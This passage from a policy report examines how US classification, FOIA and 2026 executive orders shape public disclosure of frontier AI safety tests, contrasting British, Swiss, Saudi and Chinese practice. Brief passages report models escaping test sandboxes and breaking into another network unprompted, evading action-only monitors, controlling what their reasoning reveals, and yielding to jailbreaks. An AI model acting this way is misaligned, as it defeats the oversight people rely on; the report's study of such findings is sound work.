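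Two other provisions could affect the biosecurity researcher who requested test reports from a government laboratory. An agency may refuse to confirm or deny that a record exists if its existence is itself classified. Her request could also prompt officials to classify the reports, because they may classify an unreleased record after someone asks for it, provided that a senior official takes part and they consider each document separately.

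For exceptionally sensitive work, the government can create a special access programme, which limits access more tightly than the classification level alone requires. Unless the president decides otherwise, only six officials and their principal deputies can create one: the attorney general, the director of national intelligence, and the heads of the State, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments. They must find that the threat to the information is exceptional and that normal controls would not protect it. They must also keep the group with access reasonably small and review the programme every year. ISOO can inspect these programmes, but an agency head can restrict that access to ISOO's director, who may know little about AI testing.

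The energy secretary could therefore put a frontier project at a national laboratory into a special access programme without asking the president, but the treasury secretary, whose department would house the Commission under S. 4825, could not. Even safety specialists with Top Secret clearance could not see the test results of a project in such a programme unless they were also admitted to it.

### Two powers over private research

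Nuclear weapons are the main exception to the ownership test. Congress created a category called Restricted Data in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 and kept it when it replaced the Act in 1954. The current definition, which the Department of Energy sets out in *Restricted Data*, covers all information about the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material such as plutonium, and the use of that material to produce energy, unless officials have removed the information from the category. The definition applies regardless of who owns the information. Goodale (1979) explained in *‘Born Classified’* that the government's theory required only that the information match the definition and that the publisher have the knowledge specified in the Act, even if nobody had classified or leaked the information.

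This rule could apply to a private AI lab that tested whether a model could design a nuclear weapon, because a good enough answer might be Restricted Data as soon as the model produced it. Restricted Data does not include information about cyberattacks, pathogens or models that deceive their developers.

The government took its theory to court in 1979, when *The Progressive*, a Wisconsin magazine, planned to publish an article by Howard Morland about how hydrogen bombs work. Morland had no security clearance and had relied on public sources and interviews. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, Judge Warren (1979) temporarily blocked publication on 9 March and issued a preliminary injunction later that month. He knew of no earlier injunction like it in American history, but he warned that a mistaken ruling against the government "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all",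 as quoted in *U.S. v. The Progressive*, an account of the case.

The defendants asked the court to reconsider, arguing that the three key concepts in the article were already public, according to a later opinion in the case, the U.S. District Court, W.D. Wisconsin's *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979). Other newspapers then published the information, the government dropped the case, and *The Progressive* ran the article that November, according to MTSU's *United States v. Progressive Inc*. Since no higher court ruled on the injunction, the case is weak authority for another injunction.

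It also showed how hard it is to suppress something that other people can work out for themselves. In AI, whether outsiders could do that would depend on whether they could use the model. They could rediscover a flaw in a model on sale to the public, but not in one that the government kept for its own use.

Patent law provides the other power. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the Patent and Trademark Office shows sensitive applications to defence agencies. If an agency concludes that publication would harm national security, the Office withholds the patent and orders the inventor to keep the invention secret, even if the government has no stake in the invention. An order lasts for up to a year, but the Office can renew it repeatedly. The inventor can claim compensation but faces criminal penalties for disobeying. About 6,000 orders were in force in the early 2020s, most of them renewals,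 according to figures the Federation of American Scientists obtained from the Office.

Patent secrecy orders have occasionally been applied to academic computer science. In 1978 the US Patent and Trademark Office imposed one on a cipher device designed by George Davida, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, and lifted it within months after he and the university protested. But these orders are poorly suited to hiding safety problems. A lab can avoid them by not applying for a patent, and they don't cover a report that a model is dangerous, because such a report isn't an invention.

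### A "born secret" law for AI

Congress could try to extend the nuclear approach to AI research. Mark and Scher (2025, *Governing AI R&D*) think officials would need a new statute, because courts now expect Congress to clearly authorise such far-reaching rules.

The First Amendment would be the harder problem. A law that stopped researchers from publishing would be a prior restraint, a ban on speech before it takes place, which courts presume to be unconstitutional. To overcome that presumption, the government would have to show that publication posed a "direct, immediate, and irreparable" threat to public safety.

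The strength of the protection would depend on what the law restricted. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect academic AI research and probably commercial research too, though perhaps less strongly. They think the First Amendment likely covers a model's algorithms but not its weights. They cite *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of State*, in which a mathematician challenged the requirement to get an export licence before publishing an encryption program. A federal court ruled in 1996 that his software was speech, but the litigation ended without a binding answer. Because models have weaker protection, the government could defend requiring a licence to release them more easily than it could defend a ban on publishing research.

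The Atomic Energy Act is a weaker precedent for classifying AI research than Mark and Scher suggest, if only because nobody has defined dangerous AI research as clearly as the Act defines Restricted Data. The constitutional test would also be difficult to meet for most safety findings. Working instructions for making a pathogen might meet it, but a statement that a model had failed a test, or that its developer had ignored a warning, almost certainly would not.

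Ownership would let the government avoid most of this argument. Anyone who wants access to classified information must sign a nondisclosure agreement. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court enforced a similar agreement against a former CIA officer who had published a book about Vietnam without submitting it for review. He had to hand over his profits, even though the government did not claim that the book contained classified information.

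Researchers at a nationalised lab would face the same choice between signing and losing access to their work. Those who left before the takeover would be freer to speak, although the government might inherit their confidentiality agreements with the company.

### Secrecy that protects officials

The Obama administration's order forbids officials to classify information in order to hide lawbreaking, inefficiency or error, or to prevent embarrassment. Officials have used secrecy for those purposes. Between 1945 and 1947, doctors working with the US atomic programme injected plutonium into 18 hospital patients, usually without telling them what it was. In April 1947 Colonel O. G. Haywood of the Atomic Energy Commission instructed an official at Oak Ridge that documents should be classified as secret if they mentioned human experiments and "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result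 in legal suits". The public did not learn of the memo until the 1990s.

Haywood's stated reasons had nothing to do with foreign enemies. But he wrote the memo before President Nixon's 1972 order first prohibited classifying information to prevent embarrassment. The memo is therefore better evidence of the temptation to hide embarrassing information than of the ban's failure, though it stayed secret for another two decades after the order.

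A later case raises more doubt about the ban. In 2004 the US Army marked as secret a report on soldiers' abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq. When reporters asked why, neither the defence secretary nor the general beside him could explain.

The ban is hard to enforce because the same document can be both dangerous to release and embarrassing. An official who classifies a report on a model's hacking ability can give a genuine security reason without mentioning that the report also makes the lab look careless.

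Officials also have wide discretion over declassification. In July 2026 President Trump said that Bill Pulte, the acting director of national intelligence, could declassify "whatever" he wanted (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Trump says Pulte can declassify 'whatever' he wants*). An administration that treats declassification this way could publish a state-owned lab's reassuring results and keep the alarming ones secret.

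### How much the government over-classifies

Nobody has reliably measured how much classified information should be public. In 2004 Carol Haave, a senior Defense Department official, told a House subcommittee that over-classification might be as high as 50%. Thomas Kean, who chaired the commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001, thought that about three-quarters of the classified material he had read did not need to be secret. Both had seen a great deal of classified material, but their estimates are impressions. "Over-classified" can also mean that a document should have been classified at a lower level.

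In fiscal 2024 the Information Security Oversight Office found errors in 34% of the 161 classified documents it checked, but the most common error was a missing list of sources, which doesn't show that a document was wrongly classified. Its review of nine classification guides is more relevant to AI. The guides came from the State Department, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency and the Commerce Department, which tests frontier models. Only one guide met every requirement, and three either gave no specific reasons for secrecy or left too much to the reader's judgement. Vague guides encourage cautious employees to classify too much, because they are more likely to get into trouble for a leak than for classifying something unnecessarily.

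Defenders of the classification system can reply that reviews and appeals correct some of its mistakes. Anyone can ask an agency to review a classified record, and can eventually appeal to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel, whose members come from the main security departments and the National Archives. In fiscal 2024 the panel ruled on 33 documents, declassifying 20 in full and six in part. This suggests the panel is willing to overrule agencies, although people presumably appeal when they think they have a good case.

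The panel is too slow to help with AI safety. It decided 14 appeals that year and closed another 44 without a ruling, while about 1,200 were waiting. At that pace it would need about 20 years to clear the queue, even if nobody filed another appeal. One of the successful appeals concerned US involvement in Laos in 1961. In August 2026 ISOO reported that more than half of the cases were before the panel because an agency had missed a deadline, and announced that the panel would send some of them back and try to resolve similar appeals together.

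Even prominent requests for declassification can go unmet for decades. The Public Interest Declassification Board complains in its *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026) that 17 interview transcripts from the 9/11 Commission are still classified, against the commission's wishes.

Challenges from inside the government could work faster because employees can see which documents exist. The order encourages them to object to improper classification and forbids retaliation. But only one such challenge reached the panel in fiscal 2024. The panel upheld the National Security Agency's decision to classify the information but told the agency to mark more precisely which parts were secret. Agencies may have resolved other challenges themselves, but the low number gives little reason to think that employees regularly press for disclosure.

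### The same flaw before and after a takeover

Suppose testers at a private lab find a short prompt that gets the lab's newest model to write working attacks on the software that controls water-treatment plants. Their report includes the prompt, the success rate and a note that a colleague had warned managers about the problem two months before release.

While the lab is private, officials cannot classify the report. The flaw does not involve nuclear weapons, and nobody has applied for a patent. The lab can publish the success rate and the warning, though it might well prefer not to. If it sends a copy to the Commerce Department's testers, they can classify their analysis of it, but the lab should remain free to publish its own findings. To prevent that, the government would have to persuade the managers not to publish or convince a judge that publication would cause immediate and irreparable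 harm. A judge might agree about the prompt, but probably not about the warning.

After nationalisation, an authorised official could classify the report on the day the testers finished it. The report would describe the vulnerabilities of a system relating to national security, and the official could easily describe the damage from releasing it, since a hostile state might use the prompt. Any owner would have a good case for keeping the prompt secret, at least until engineers had fixed the flaw. Under the order, officials should put a small amount of secret material in a separate annex whenever practicable, so a conscientious official would put the prompt in an annex and release the rest.

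A less conscientious official could mark the whole report Secret for ten years. It would be unlawful to classify the report to hide the managers' failure to act on the warning, but outsiders would not know that the report mentioned this failure. A tester could challenge the classification internally, but would risk prosecution by taking the report to a journalist. If someone harmed by an attack sued, the government could try to keep the report out of court under the state-secrets privilege.

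The half-owned lab in S. 4825 would be a less certain case. A shareholder does not normally own a company's files, but the order does not define "control", so officials could argue that half the votes and several board seats amount to it. If they succeeded, they could classify the lab's safety reports, while the public would probably still have no right to request them under FOIA.

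## What the US government has disclosed about its tests of frontier models

The US government has never owned a frontier lab, so nobody knows how readily it would classify the safety reports of a lab it owned. The closest evidence is how much officials have disclosed about their tests of private companies' models. President Trump reorganised that testing by signing Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, and over the next five months the public learned less about the tests than it had before.

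### A classified benchmark and a voluntary review

The White House order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave several departments 60 days to develop a "classified benchmarking process", meaning a secret set of tests and a secret threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The tests measure only "advanced cyber capabilities", which would include finding and exploiting flaws in software. The order does not mention biological weapons or models that deceive their developers, so the biosecurity researcher in the earlier example would still have no answer even if officials published every result.

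The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, decides whether a model is covered, after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and other officials. Giving the NSA this decision affects disclosure because a 1959 statute lets the agency withhold almost any information about its activities, even if unclassified, from FOIA requesters. The Commerce Department has no such general protection. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation had become the government's main AI testing unit, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, but the order doesn't mention the Center and gives the department only a consulting role.

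A participating developer can ask officials whether a model it is still building will be covered. If so, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the model goes to "trusted partners". Officials and the developer choose these partners together, and they get the model early partly so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure. The 30-day period ends when the partners get the model, though press reports often describe it as a wait before public release. The order does not limit how long the partners can have the model to themselves, so the public could wait much longer than a month.

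The order creates no licensing requirement, and companies can decline the review. According to a legal analysis on Mondaq, however, the review may be close to mandatory in practice, because a company that refused would risk national-security scrutiny and damage to its reputation. Within two weeks, Anthropic's experience gave the other labs a stronger reason to cooperate.

### How two labs came to restrict their models

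On 12 June the Commerce Department's export-control bureau gave Anthropic ninety minutes to comply with a directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), a brief in the group's lawsuit. The bureau relied on export-control law instead of the new order. Five members of the U.S. Senate (2026) wrote to the administration on 3 August that the directive barred all foreign nationals from the two models, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. They said Anthropic switched both models off for everyone because it could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time.

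The department and the company then negotiated in private for 18 days. On 26 June a group of trusted partners regained access to Mythos 5, and on 30 June the department lifted the controls. Later accounts described the suspected weakness as a narrow jailbreak (a jailbreak is a way around a model's safeguards). In August the senators were still asking how officials distinguish an isolated jailbreak from an ability that makes a model too dangerous to release.

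On the day that the partners regained access to Mythos 5, OpenAI limited its newest model, GPT-5.6, to partners that the government had vetted. Protect Democracy's brief notes that OpenAI did so at the government's request and without any public order. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, by the AI-policy consultant De Mooy (2026), reports that the restricted release lasted two weeks.

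The second episode is more worrying for outside scrutiny than the first, although it was much less disruptive. A formal directive at least creates a document that someone can request or challenge in court. If an official asks for a change by telephone and the company agrees, there may be no record. The senators seem to have recognized this problem, since they asked how the administration documents the changes it requests, formally or informally, and how it complies with FOIA and the Federal Records Act.

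### The Center stops publishing

On 9 June the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told the Center to pause its public reports on AI models while the government implemented the order. *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) attributes the claim to several unnamed people familiar with the matter.

Before then, in September 2025, the Center had published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It found that agents built on the most secure of these models were 12 times as likely as leading US models to follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks. In late 2024 the Center's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, had published the results of pre-release tests that it and its British counterpart ran on one Anthropic model and one OpenAI model. These reports gave outsiders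 information about the models that did not come from the developers.

The White House's work on a framework for reviewing models was supposed to justify the pause, but the pause continued after that work ended in August. In November, the Associated Press reported that the Center had stopped publishing its research. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), the story as carried by ABC News, reports that the Center had by then been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It had no permanent director, and its budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's. The evidence that the Center was told to stop publishing comes from anonymous sources, but the halt in publishing is consistent with it.

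Two former officials also told the Associated Press that the Center's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political staff will soften the Center's findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the Center more influence and money. Both groups could be right, because a better-funded Center could test more models and still publish nothing.

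The Center's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, has continued its public-facing work on AI. In July it launched a separate platform that uses exclusive data to grade models' performance in selected areas (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). These grades are useful to buyers, but they do not replace a report on whether a model can break into a hospital's network.

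### The framework that only companies could read

On 3 August a White House official confirmed that the voluntary framework was complete but would not describe it. The order had classified the benchmark and the threshold but not the framework, and many observers expected to read it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) quotes the official as saying that even if something is unclassified, "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

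Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already commented on a draft. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that White House staff went through the framework with a group of companies the day after the announcement, and that only participants would get the details. The companies under review therefore knew more about the rules than the legislators who might want to improve them.

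Some of the framework's contents leaked. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), citing people briefed on the meetings, reported that the framework applies only to closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private. A covered model must have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national-security risks, but the framework does not clearly define either condition. During the review, the model would stay in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who used it. Officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible. This should make the results more accurate, since developers often change a model late in its development, but it leaves little time to fix any problems the testers find.

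Protect Democracy's FOIA lawsuit produced few further details. In mid-September the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy sent the group 132 pages, nearly all of them redacted. The AI researcher and critic Gary Marcus read them and found little beyond the names of two officials who took part in the discussions (Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to the framework's text, the names of the trusted partners, the legal authority for the review, and the terms on which companies join GOLD EAGLE, a government clearinghouse for software flaws.

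On 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director refused to release anything, despite an agreement that the two sides had reached in September, as reported in The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The most detailed account of the refusal comes from a small news site, in Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), which summarises the office's letter and its index of withheld documents. The government found 30 records, 60 pages in all:

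| Record | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", 31 July | 7 | 1 (classified), 3 (secrecy under another law), 5 (internal or privileged material) |
| Draft of an executive order on AI security, 24 May | 7 | 5 |
| 28 messages to AI labs identifying trusted partners, 25 June to 17 September | 46 | 1, 3, 4 (confidential business information) |

Even this list shows that officials were approving partners by 25 June, more than a month before they finished the framework. The only document the government identified on its legal authority is a draft that predates the order. The partners' names come from customer lists that the labs supplied in confidence, which suggests that the partners are largely the labs' existing customers.

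Some of the government's claims look doubtful. Exemption 1 covers only properly classified records, yet in August a White House official described the framework as unclassified. Either the official was speaking loosely or someone classified the framework later, which the rules allow even after a FOIA request. In its letter, the government also warns of "grave damage" to national security, which falls between the official levels of "serious" and "exceptionally grave" damage.

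For Exemption 3, the government cites the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. That law protects technical information about threats and defences that companies share with the government, and it is hard to see how rules for reviewing models would qualify. Exemption 5 is also a poor fit for a finished policy, unless the government can show that the document records confidential advice to the president. The Exemption 4 claim is the most plausible, because companies normally keep their customer lists private. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on any of these claims by 6 November.

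### Good and bad reasons for secrecy

Officials have good reasons to keep some of this secret. Mythos 5 can find security flaws in software, and the Brennan Center, a legal institute that criticised the Fable 5 restriction, acknowledges that attackers could use that ability to freeze payment networks or shut down hospitals. A public ranking of models by hacking ability would help attackers choose one. If the test questions were public, developers could train on them, and the scores would no longer mean much. A list of trusted partners would show thieves where to look for a powerful model that nobody else has. Companies may also share less with the government if they expect it to make their secrets public.

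The case for government testing grew stronger in July, when OpenAI models escaped their test environment during an internal evaluation and broke into another company's network without being instructed to. The senators cited this as a reason for the government to act and accepted that officials might have had real security concerns about Anthropic's models. They asked for an unclassified reply, with a classified annex if necessary.

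Critics mostly want the government to publish the rules rather than the test questions. On 9 September a coalition led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the Center for Democracy and Technology asked the president to publish the framework, but accepted that he might need to withhold parts of it. The 28 signatories included Public Citizen and the Center for American Progress on the left, and Americans for Prosperity on the right. R Street, the think tank that published Thierer's case against state ownership, also signed. The signatories argued that a framework known only to the largest companies would help them entrench themselves.

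The senators also argued that customers who cannot predict when the US government will switch off an American model may choose a Chinese one. They noted that one Chinese lab's share price roughly doubled after the June suspension. A single share price is weak evidence, but the general point is reasonable, because a bank that builds its fraud detection on a model needs to know what could make that model unavailable.

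Keeping the benchmark secret is much easier to defend than keeping the framework secret, because knowing how long a review can last or how a company can appeal would not help anyone attack a power station.

### The comparison with export controls

De Mooy accepts that security reviews before release are reasonable in principle. She compares them with export controls on technologies with both civilian and military uses. For decades the US government has published the thresholds for those controls, such as key lengths for encryption and performance figures for computing hardware. Companies could therefore work out their obligations while the government kept its assessment methods classified. De Mooy proposes a similar system for AI, in which a public threshold would tell developers when to expect a review but the tests themselves would be secret.

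The comparison is imperfect because anyone can look up the key length of an encryption product, but a model's hacking ability becomes clear only when someone tests it. Computing power is easier to measure, and lawmakers have used thresholds of 10<sup>25</sup> and 10<sup>26</sup> operations. But De Mooy concedes that developers can stay just below such a threshold, that better algorithms make it obsolete, and that cheap additional training can give a model new abilities without crossing it. These are strong objections to using computing power to decide whether a model is dangerous, but they matter less if the threshold only determines which models officials should examine. A threshold that covers too many models wastes some of the testers' time but reveals no secrets.

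De Mooy also sets out five questions that a developer, a customer or a member of Congress should be able to answer about the review. Few of them have a satisfactory public answer:

| Question | What the government has published | What others have reported |
|---|---|---|
| What makes a model covered? | It must cross a classified threshold on cyber tests | Only closed models count, and "state-of-the-art" has no clear definition |
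| How long can a review last, and what happens when time runs out? | Up to 30 days before release to partners, with nothing on what follows | OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6 for about two weeks |
| Who gets early access, and by what criteria? | Officials and developers choose the partners together | About 100 organisations have access, under unpublished criteria |
| How can a developer contest a decision? | The order provides no appeal | Anthropic negotiated in private for 18 days |
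| What will the public learn, and when? | The order requires no public reports | The Center stopped publishing, and the government withheld all 30 records |

De Mooy wants officials to publish, at a minimum, yearly figures on how many models they reviewed, how long the reviews took and what they decided. These figures would show whether the review ever delayed or changed a release, but they would not let an independent researcher judge whether a particular model was safe. The government had still not published the framework in mid-October, according to Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*. The uncertainties he lists include whether the framework stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Such a restriction could affect the British testers, who publish more than the Americans do.

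### What the British institute publishes

The UK AI Security Institute belongs to a government department and tests models from many of the same companies. In December 2026 the institute reported, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and have become better at controlling what their written reasoning reveals when testers ask them to. In another test, the institute told models to escape from weak simulated sandboxes (closed-off computing environments). Recent models got past a monitor that could see only their actions more often than earlier ones. The institute concluded that no other method can yet fully replace reading a model's reasoning.

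A state body published these findings even though they are unwelcome for the developers and could be of some use to an attacker. They concern monitoring, however, and the American order concerns hacking, so a fairer comparison is the institute's December 2025 report, which covered hacking. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models could complete about half of a set of apprentice-level cyber tasks, up from roughly a tenth in early 2024. The institute told the public how fast this danger was growing without publishing a method of attack.

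The British approach also has limits. The institute chooses which results to release and holds back material that is sensitive for security or commercial reasons. It has often concealed which model produced which result. In May 2024 it published results for five models under the names of colours, so readers could learn that some leading models had weak safeguards but not which ones.

Britain's example shows that a government can test dangerous models and still publish useful findings, but it is weaker evidence about how a government would treat a lab it owned. The institute does not decide whether a model may be released, and most of the models it tests come from American companies, so a bad result rarely embarrasses a British minister. The American officials who restricted Fable 5 had to defend that decision, and the evidence might have made it look excessive. Officials responsible for a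 state-owned lab would also have to defend the lab's safety record.

The change at the American Center is in some ways more revealing than the difference between the two countries. Less than a year before the reported pause, the same administration let the Center publish a detailed evaluation under the same FOIA and classification rules. The administration did not need to own a lab to change its approach. British ministers set up their institute without legislation, so they could probably stop its reports just as easily.

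## What existing publicly funded AI projects publish

The American and British testers examine companies' models, but a few governments have also paid for their own. Apertus, the Swiss model that Nathan Sanders and Schneier praise for its transparency, is the most open of these. Two federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, lead the project with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. They released the first version in September 2025 and version 1.5 in July 2026, each in sizes of 8 billion and 70 billion parameters (another name for weights).

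### What the Apertus team released

Anyone can download the Apertus 1.5 weights and use them commercially. The download page, the Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus v1.5 8B*, requires users to first accept a use policy and share a username and email address. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) lists nine sets of weights, including the finished models and copies saved after earlier stages of training. Researchers can use these copies to find the stage at which a bad behaviour appeared.

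The training data are also public. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team trained the model's first version on 15 trillion tokens, or fragments of text, in 1,811 languages. The team left out websites whose owners had blocked AI crawlers, even when older copies of the pages existed. For version 1.5, the team lists every dataset with its version and licence. A safety researcher can therefore check whether the model was trained on hazardous biology papers, instead of guessing from its answers.

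The Apertus team also publishes its training code and settings, and runs a website for studies of the models' inner workings, including studies that failed. In one study, a tool for detecting hallucinations worked on Meta's Llama but at first failed on Apertus. The researchers traced the problem to signals that grew about a hundredfold in the model's deeper layers, and fixed the tool.

Some of the published safety results are unflattering. On HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, the smaller model complied with 1.3% of direct requests but 31.5% of those that used human-written jailbreaks. The larger model invented answers to short factual questions in 60% of cases, compared with 54% for its predecessor.

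The team also tests by hand whether its models would help someone make weapons, break into computers or abuse children. Anyone who has the weights can train a model to stop refusing requests, so the testers examine copies with the refusals removed to see what the model could contribute to an attack. They also give outside evaluators access to these copies. Xu and colleagues write that a single risk can block a release if it is both likely and severe.

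Even this team withholds the criteria for its manual tests because they could help malicious users, although it names the subjects tested. It provides the review report only on request. ETH Zurich and EPFL are subject to Switzerland's freedom-of-information law, so a researcher whom they refused could challenge the decision, although the law has an exemption for security. The team released the weights for version 1.5 in July and the technical report, with the detailed test results, in October, so people could use the model for about three months before they could read most of the evidence on its safety.

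The reports give more detail on computing than on money. The first version used up to 4,096 processors at a time. Training a model of this type takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so the larger model needed about 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion, or 6.3 × 10<sup>24</sup>, operations. The 2 trillion tokens added for version 1.5 bring the total to about 7.1 × 10<sup>24</sup>, which is below the 10<sup>25</sup> at which S. 4825 would start to count a model. Outsiders can calculate this because the team published the parameter and token counts, which OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish for their leading models.

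The governance documents include a charter of principles for the models' behaviour, the paperwork for the European Union's AI Act, and the names of more than a hundred contributors.

### The Genesis Mission

The White House's *Executive Order 14363* (2025) launched the Genesis Mission, the US Department of Energy's AI programme, on 24 November 2025 and compared its urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project. The order directs the department to build a single platform that combines its supercomputers with federal scientific data, trains AI models for particular sciences, and runs agents that test hypotheses. The programme involves the national laboratories, including those that design nuclear weapons, as well as universities, companies, production plants and "national security sites".

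Each year the energy secretary must report on the Mission to the president, through the president's science adviser and the budget director. The first report was due by 24 November 2026. It must cover the platform's capabilities, its users, its research results, its partnerships with companies, and any new powers or support it needs. The order does not require the report to cover accidents or tests for dangerous abilities, and it does not require anyone to publish the report. Someone could request it from the department under FOIA, but officials might withhold it as confidential advice to the president.

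The order provides for outsiders, including students and research fellows, to use the platform as collaborators after vetting. They must follow the rules on classification, export controls and trade secrets. A scientist could use this route to design a battery with a Genesis model, but the order creates no similar route for scientists who want to check whether the model is dangerous.

| Item | Apertus 1.5 | Genesis Mission, under its founding order |
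|---|---|---|
| Weights | Public, with copies from several training stages | No duty to publish; the department sets terms for sharing models with partners |
| Training data | Public, with versions and licences | A mixture of open, federal and proprietary data, with vetting of users |
| Training method | Public code, settings and technical reports | The yearly report must mention scientific publications |
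| Safety tests | Public scores; manual test criteria withheld | No duty to test for dangerous abilities or publish results |
| Cost | Public figures on computing | Not a required subject of the yearly report |
| Governance | Public charter and use policy | The energy secretary runs the Mission and reports to the president |

The table is somewhat unfair to the Mission, because it compares what one team did with what an order requires of another. The laboratories publish a great deal of ordinary science without being ordered to, and may well release many of their models, but outsiders have no assurance that they will release any particular one. Congress could provide that assurance by making publication a condition of the programme's funding. LawAI, a legal research institute, points out that the order cannot supply new money or legal authority, so the full programme depends partly on Congress.

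### State-backed developers in Saudi Arabia and China

Governments that are much less open than Switzerland's have also released models. Saudi Arabia's data and AI authority published the weights of a 7-billion-parameter version of ALLaM, its Arabic and English model. Its developers have described the training data but not released all of it.

The Swiss team could therefore run its own safety tests on the Saudi model. Hernández-Cano and colleagues found that ALLaM complied with 7% of HarmBench requests, against 32% for the larger Apertus model. On another test, ALLaM produced toxic text more often, in 1.6% of cases against 0.2% for Apertus. Having the weights let foreign researchers test a state's model without a records request or the developer's help, though they could not learn from the weights whether anyone in Riyadh had objected to the release.

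Saudi Arabia's interim rules from 2020 let people request unprotected information from public bodies, but the authority that issued them also built the ALLaM language model. It is unclear whether the rules would apply to Humain, the state-owned AI company that now offers a larger ALLaM model.

In China, it can be hard to tell which developers are state-backed. The Congressional Research Service cites a study that found that 71% of Chinese AI firms with both government and private venture capital received the government money first. The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory is a clearer case because the city government supports it. It has published weights, technical reports and some training data for its InternLM models.

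In July 2025 the laboratory also published a study of leading models from several developers, covering seven kinds of risk, including hacking, biological and chemical weapons, and deception. The laboratory found that none had crossed its "red lines", but it could not rule out that most had passed an earlier warning level for biological and chemical risks. This is more than the American Center was publishing in late 2026. But the laboratory chose what to release, and outsiders have little power to obtain the rest.

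China's regulations on open government information let people request records from administrative bodies, but they exclude state secrets and generally do not cover the files of laboratories or companies. A 2024 revision of the state-secrets law also protects "work secrets", which are not state secrets but could cause harm if leaked. Developers of public chatbots must submit security assessments to the internet regulator, which publishes the names of the services it has registered but not the assessments.

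### What official lists leave out

US agencies publish yearly inventories of how they use AI. The 2024 inventories listed more than 1,700 uses. The Office of Management and Budget last revised the inventory rules in April 2025, in memorandum M-25-21. The rules exempt the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, and do not cover AI in national security systems at other agencies, so a government's most powerful model could be missing from the inventories.

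Federal law defines these systems by what they do. They include systems used for intelligence, military command or weapons, and systems that need protection because they hold classified information. The Energy Department could therefore list a chatbot that helps its staff with paperwork and omit a far more capable model on a classified network at Livermore. The list would still look long and complete. Entries for the models that do appear mainly describe what the agency uses the AI for, and do not reproduce the safety tests.

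President Trump set out separate rules for the excluded systems on 5 June 2026 in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The memorandum tells the military and intelligence agencies to adopt commercial models quickly, but allows them to develop their own where commercial ones are unsuitable. It also directs the energy secretary to develop ways of using AI for national security through the Genesis Mission, whose founding order listed stronger national security among its aims. If the government built a frontier model for its military or intelligence agencies, this memorandum would apply.

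The memorandum requires plenty of reporting, nearly all of it inside the government:

- Officials had 90 days to write a policy on AI in national security systems, with its own reporting requirements. The policy should match the civilian rules "to the extent appropriate", which could produce an inventory that only cleared people may read.
- A classified annex was due by the same date.
- Agencies should end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. An agency head who makes an exception must tell two of the president's advisers within 30 days.
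- The defence secretary and the director of national intelligence had 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI, for review "prior to publication, where appropriate".

The last item could help outside researchers learn at least how the government tests its models. But it covers methods, not results, and officials decide whether publication is appropriate. The memorandum sets a firmer expectation that, after a review, officials will publish a strategy for managing AI risks, including basic security practices.

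The memorandum also repealed its Biden administration predecessor. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the privacy group EPIC, objects to the loss of the earlier policy's detailed framework, which banned some uses, identified others that needed extra scrutiny, and set minimum safeguards. The new memorandum promises to respect the Constitution and civil liberties and holds commanders responsible for doing so, but EPIC regards this as lip service. The framework helped public scrutiny because anyone could read it and compare an agency's known conduct with a specific rule. It is much harder to show that an agency has broken a general promise. The classified annex is a smaller change, since the Biden memorandum also had one.

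### From Apertus to a frontier lab

Apertus shows that a state can build a model in the open, but the Swiss government had little reason to object. Ibrahim (2026), in *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*, quotes an engineer at a company that uses the model, who estimated that the first version was about two years behind the best American models when it was released. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the main defence against misuse of Apertus is its limited ability, not its training to refuse harmful requests.

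That defence would not apply to a frontier model. If a state published the weights of a model as good at hacking as Mythos 5, criminals could remove its refusals, and nobody could recall the copies. In *Switzerland's open AI model could help guard the web*, Ibrahim (2026) raises this danger even for models like Apertus, which could help people attack computer networks as well as defend them.

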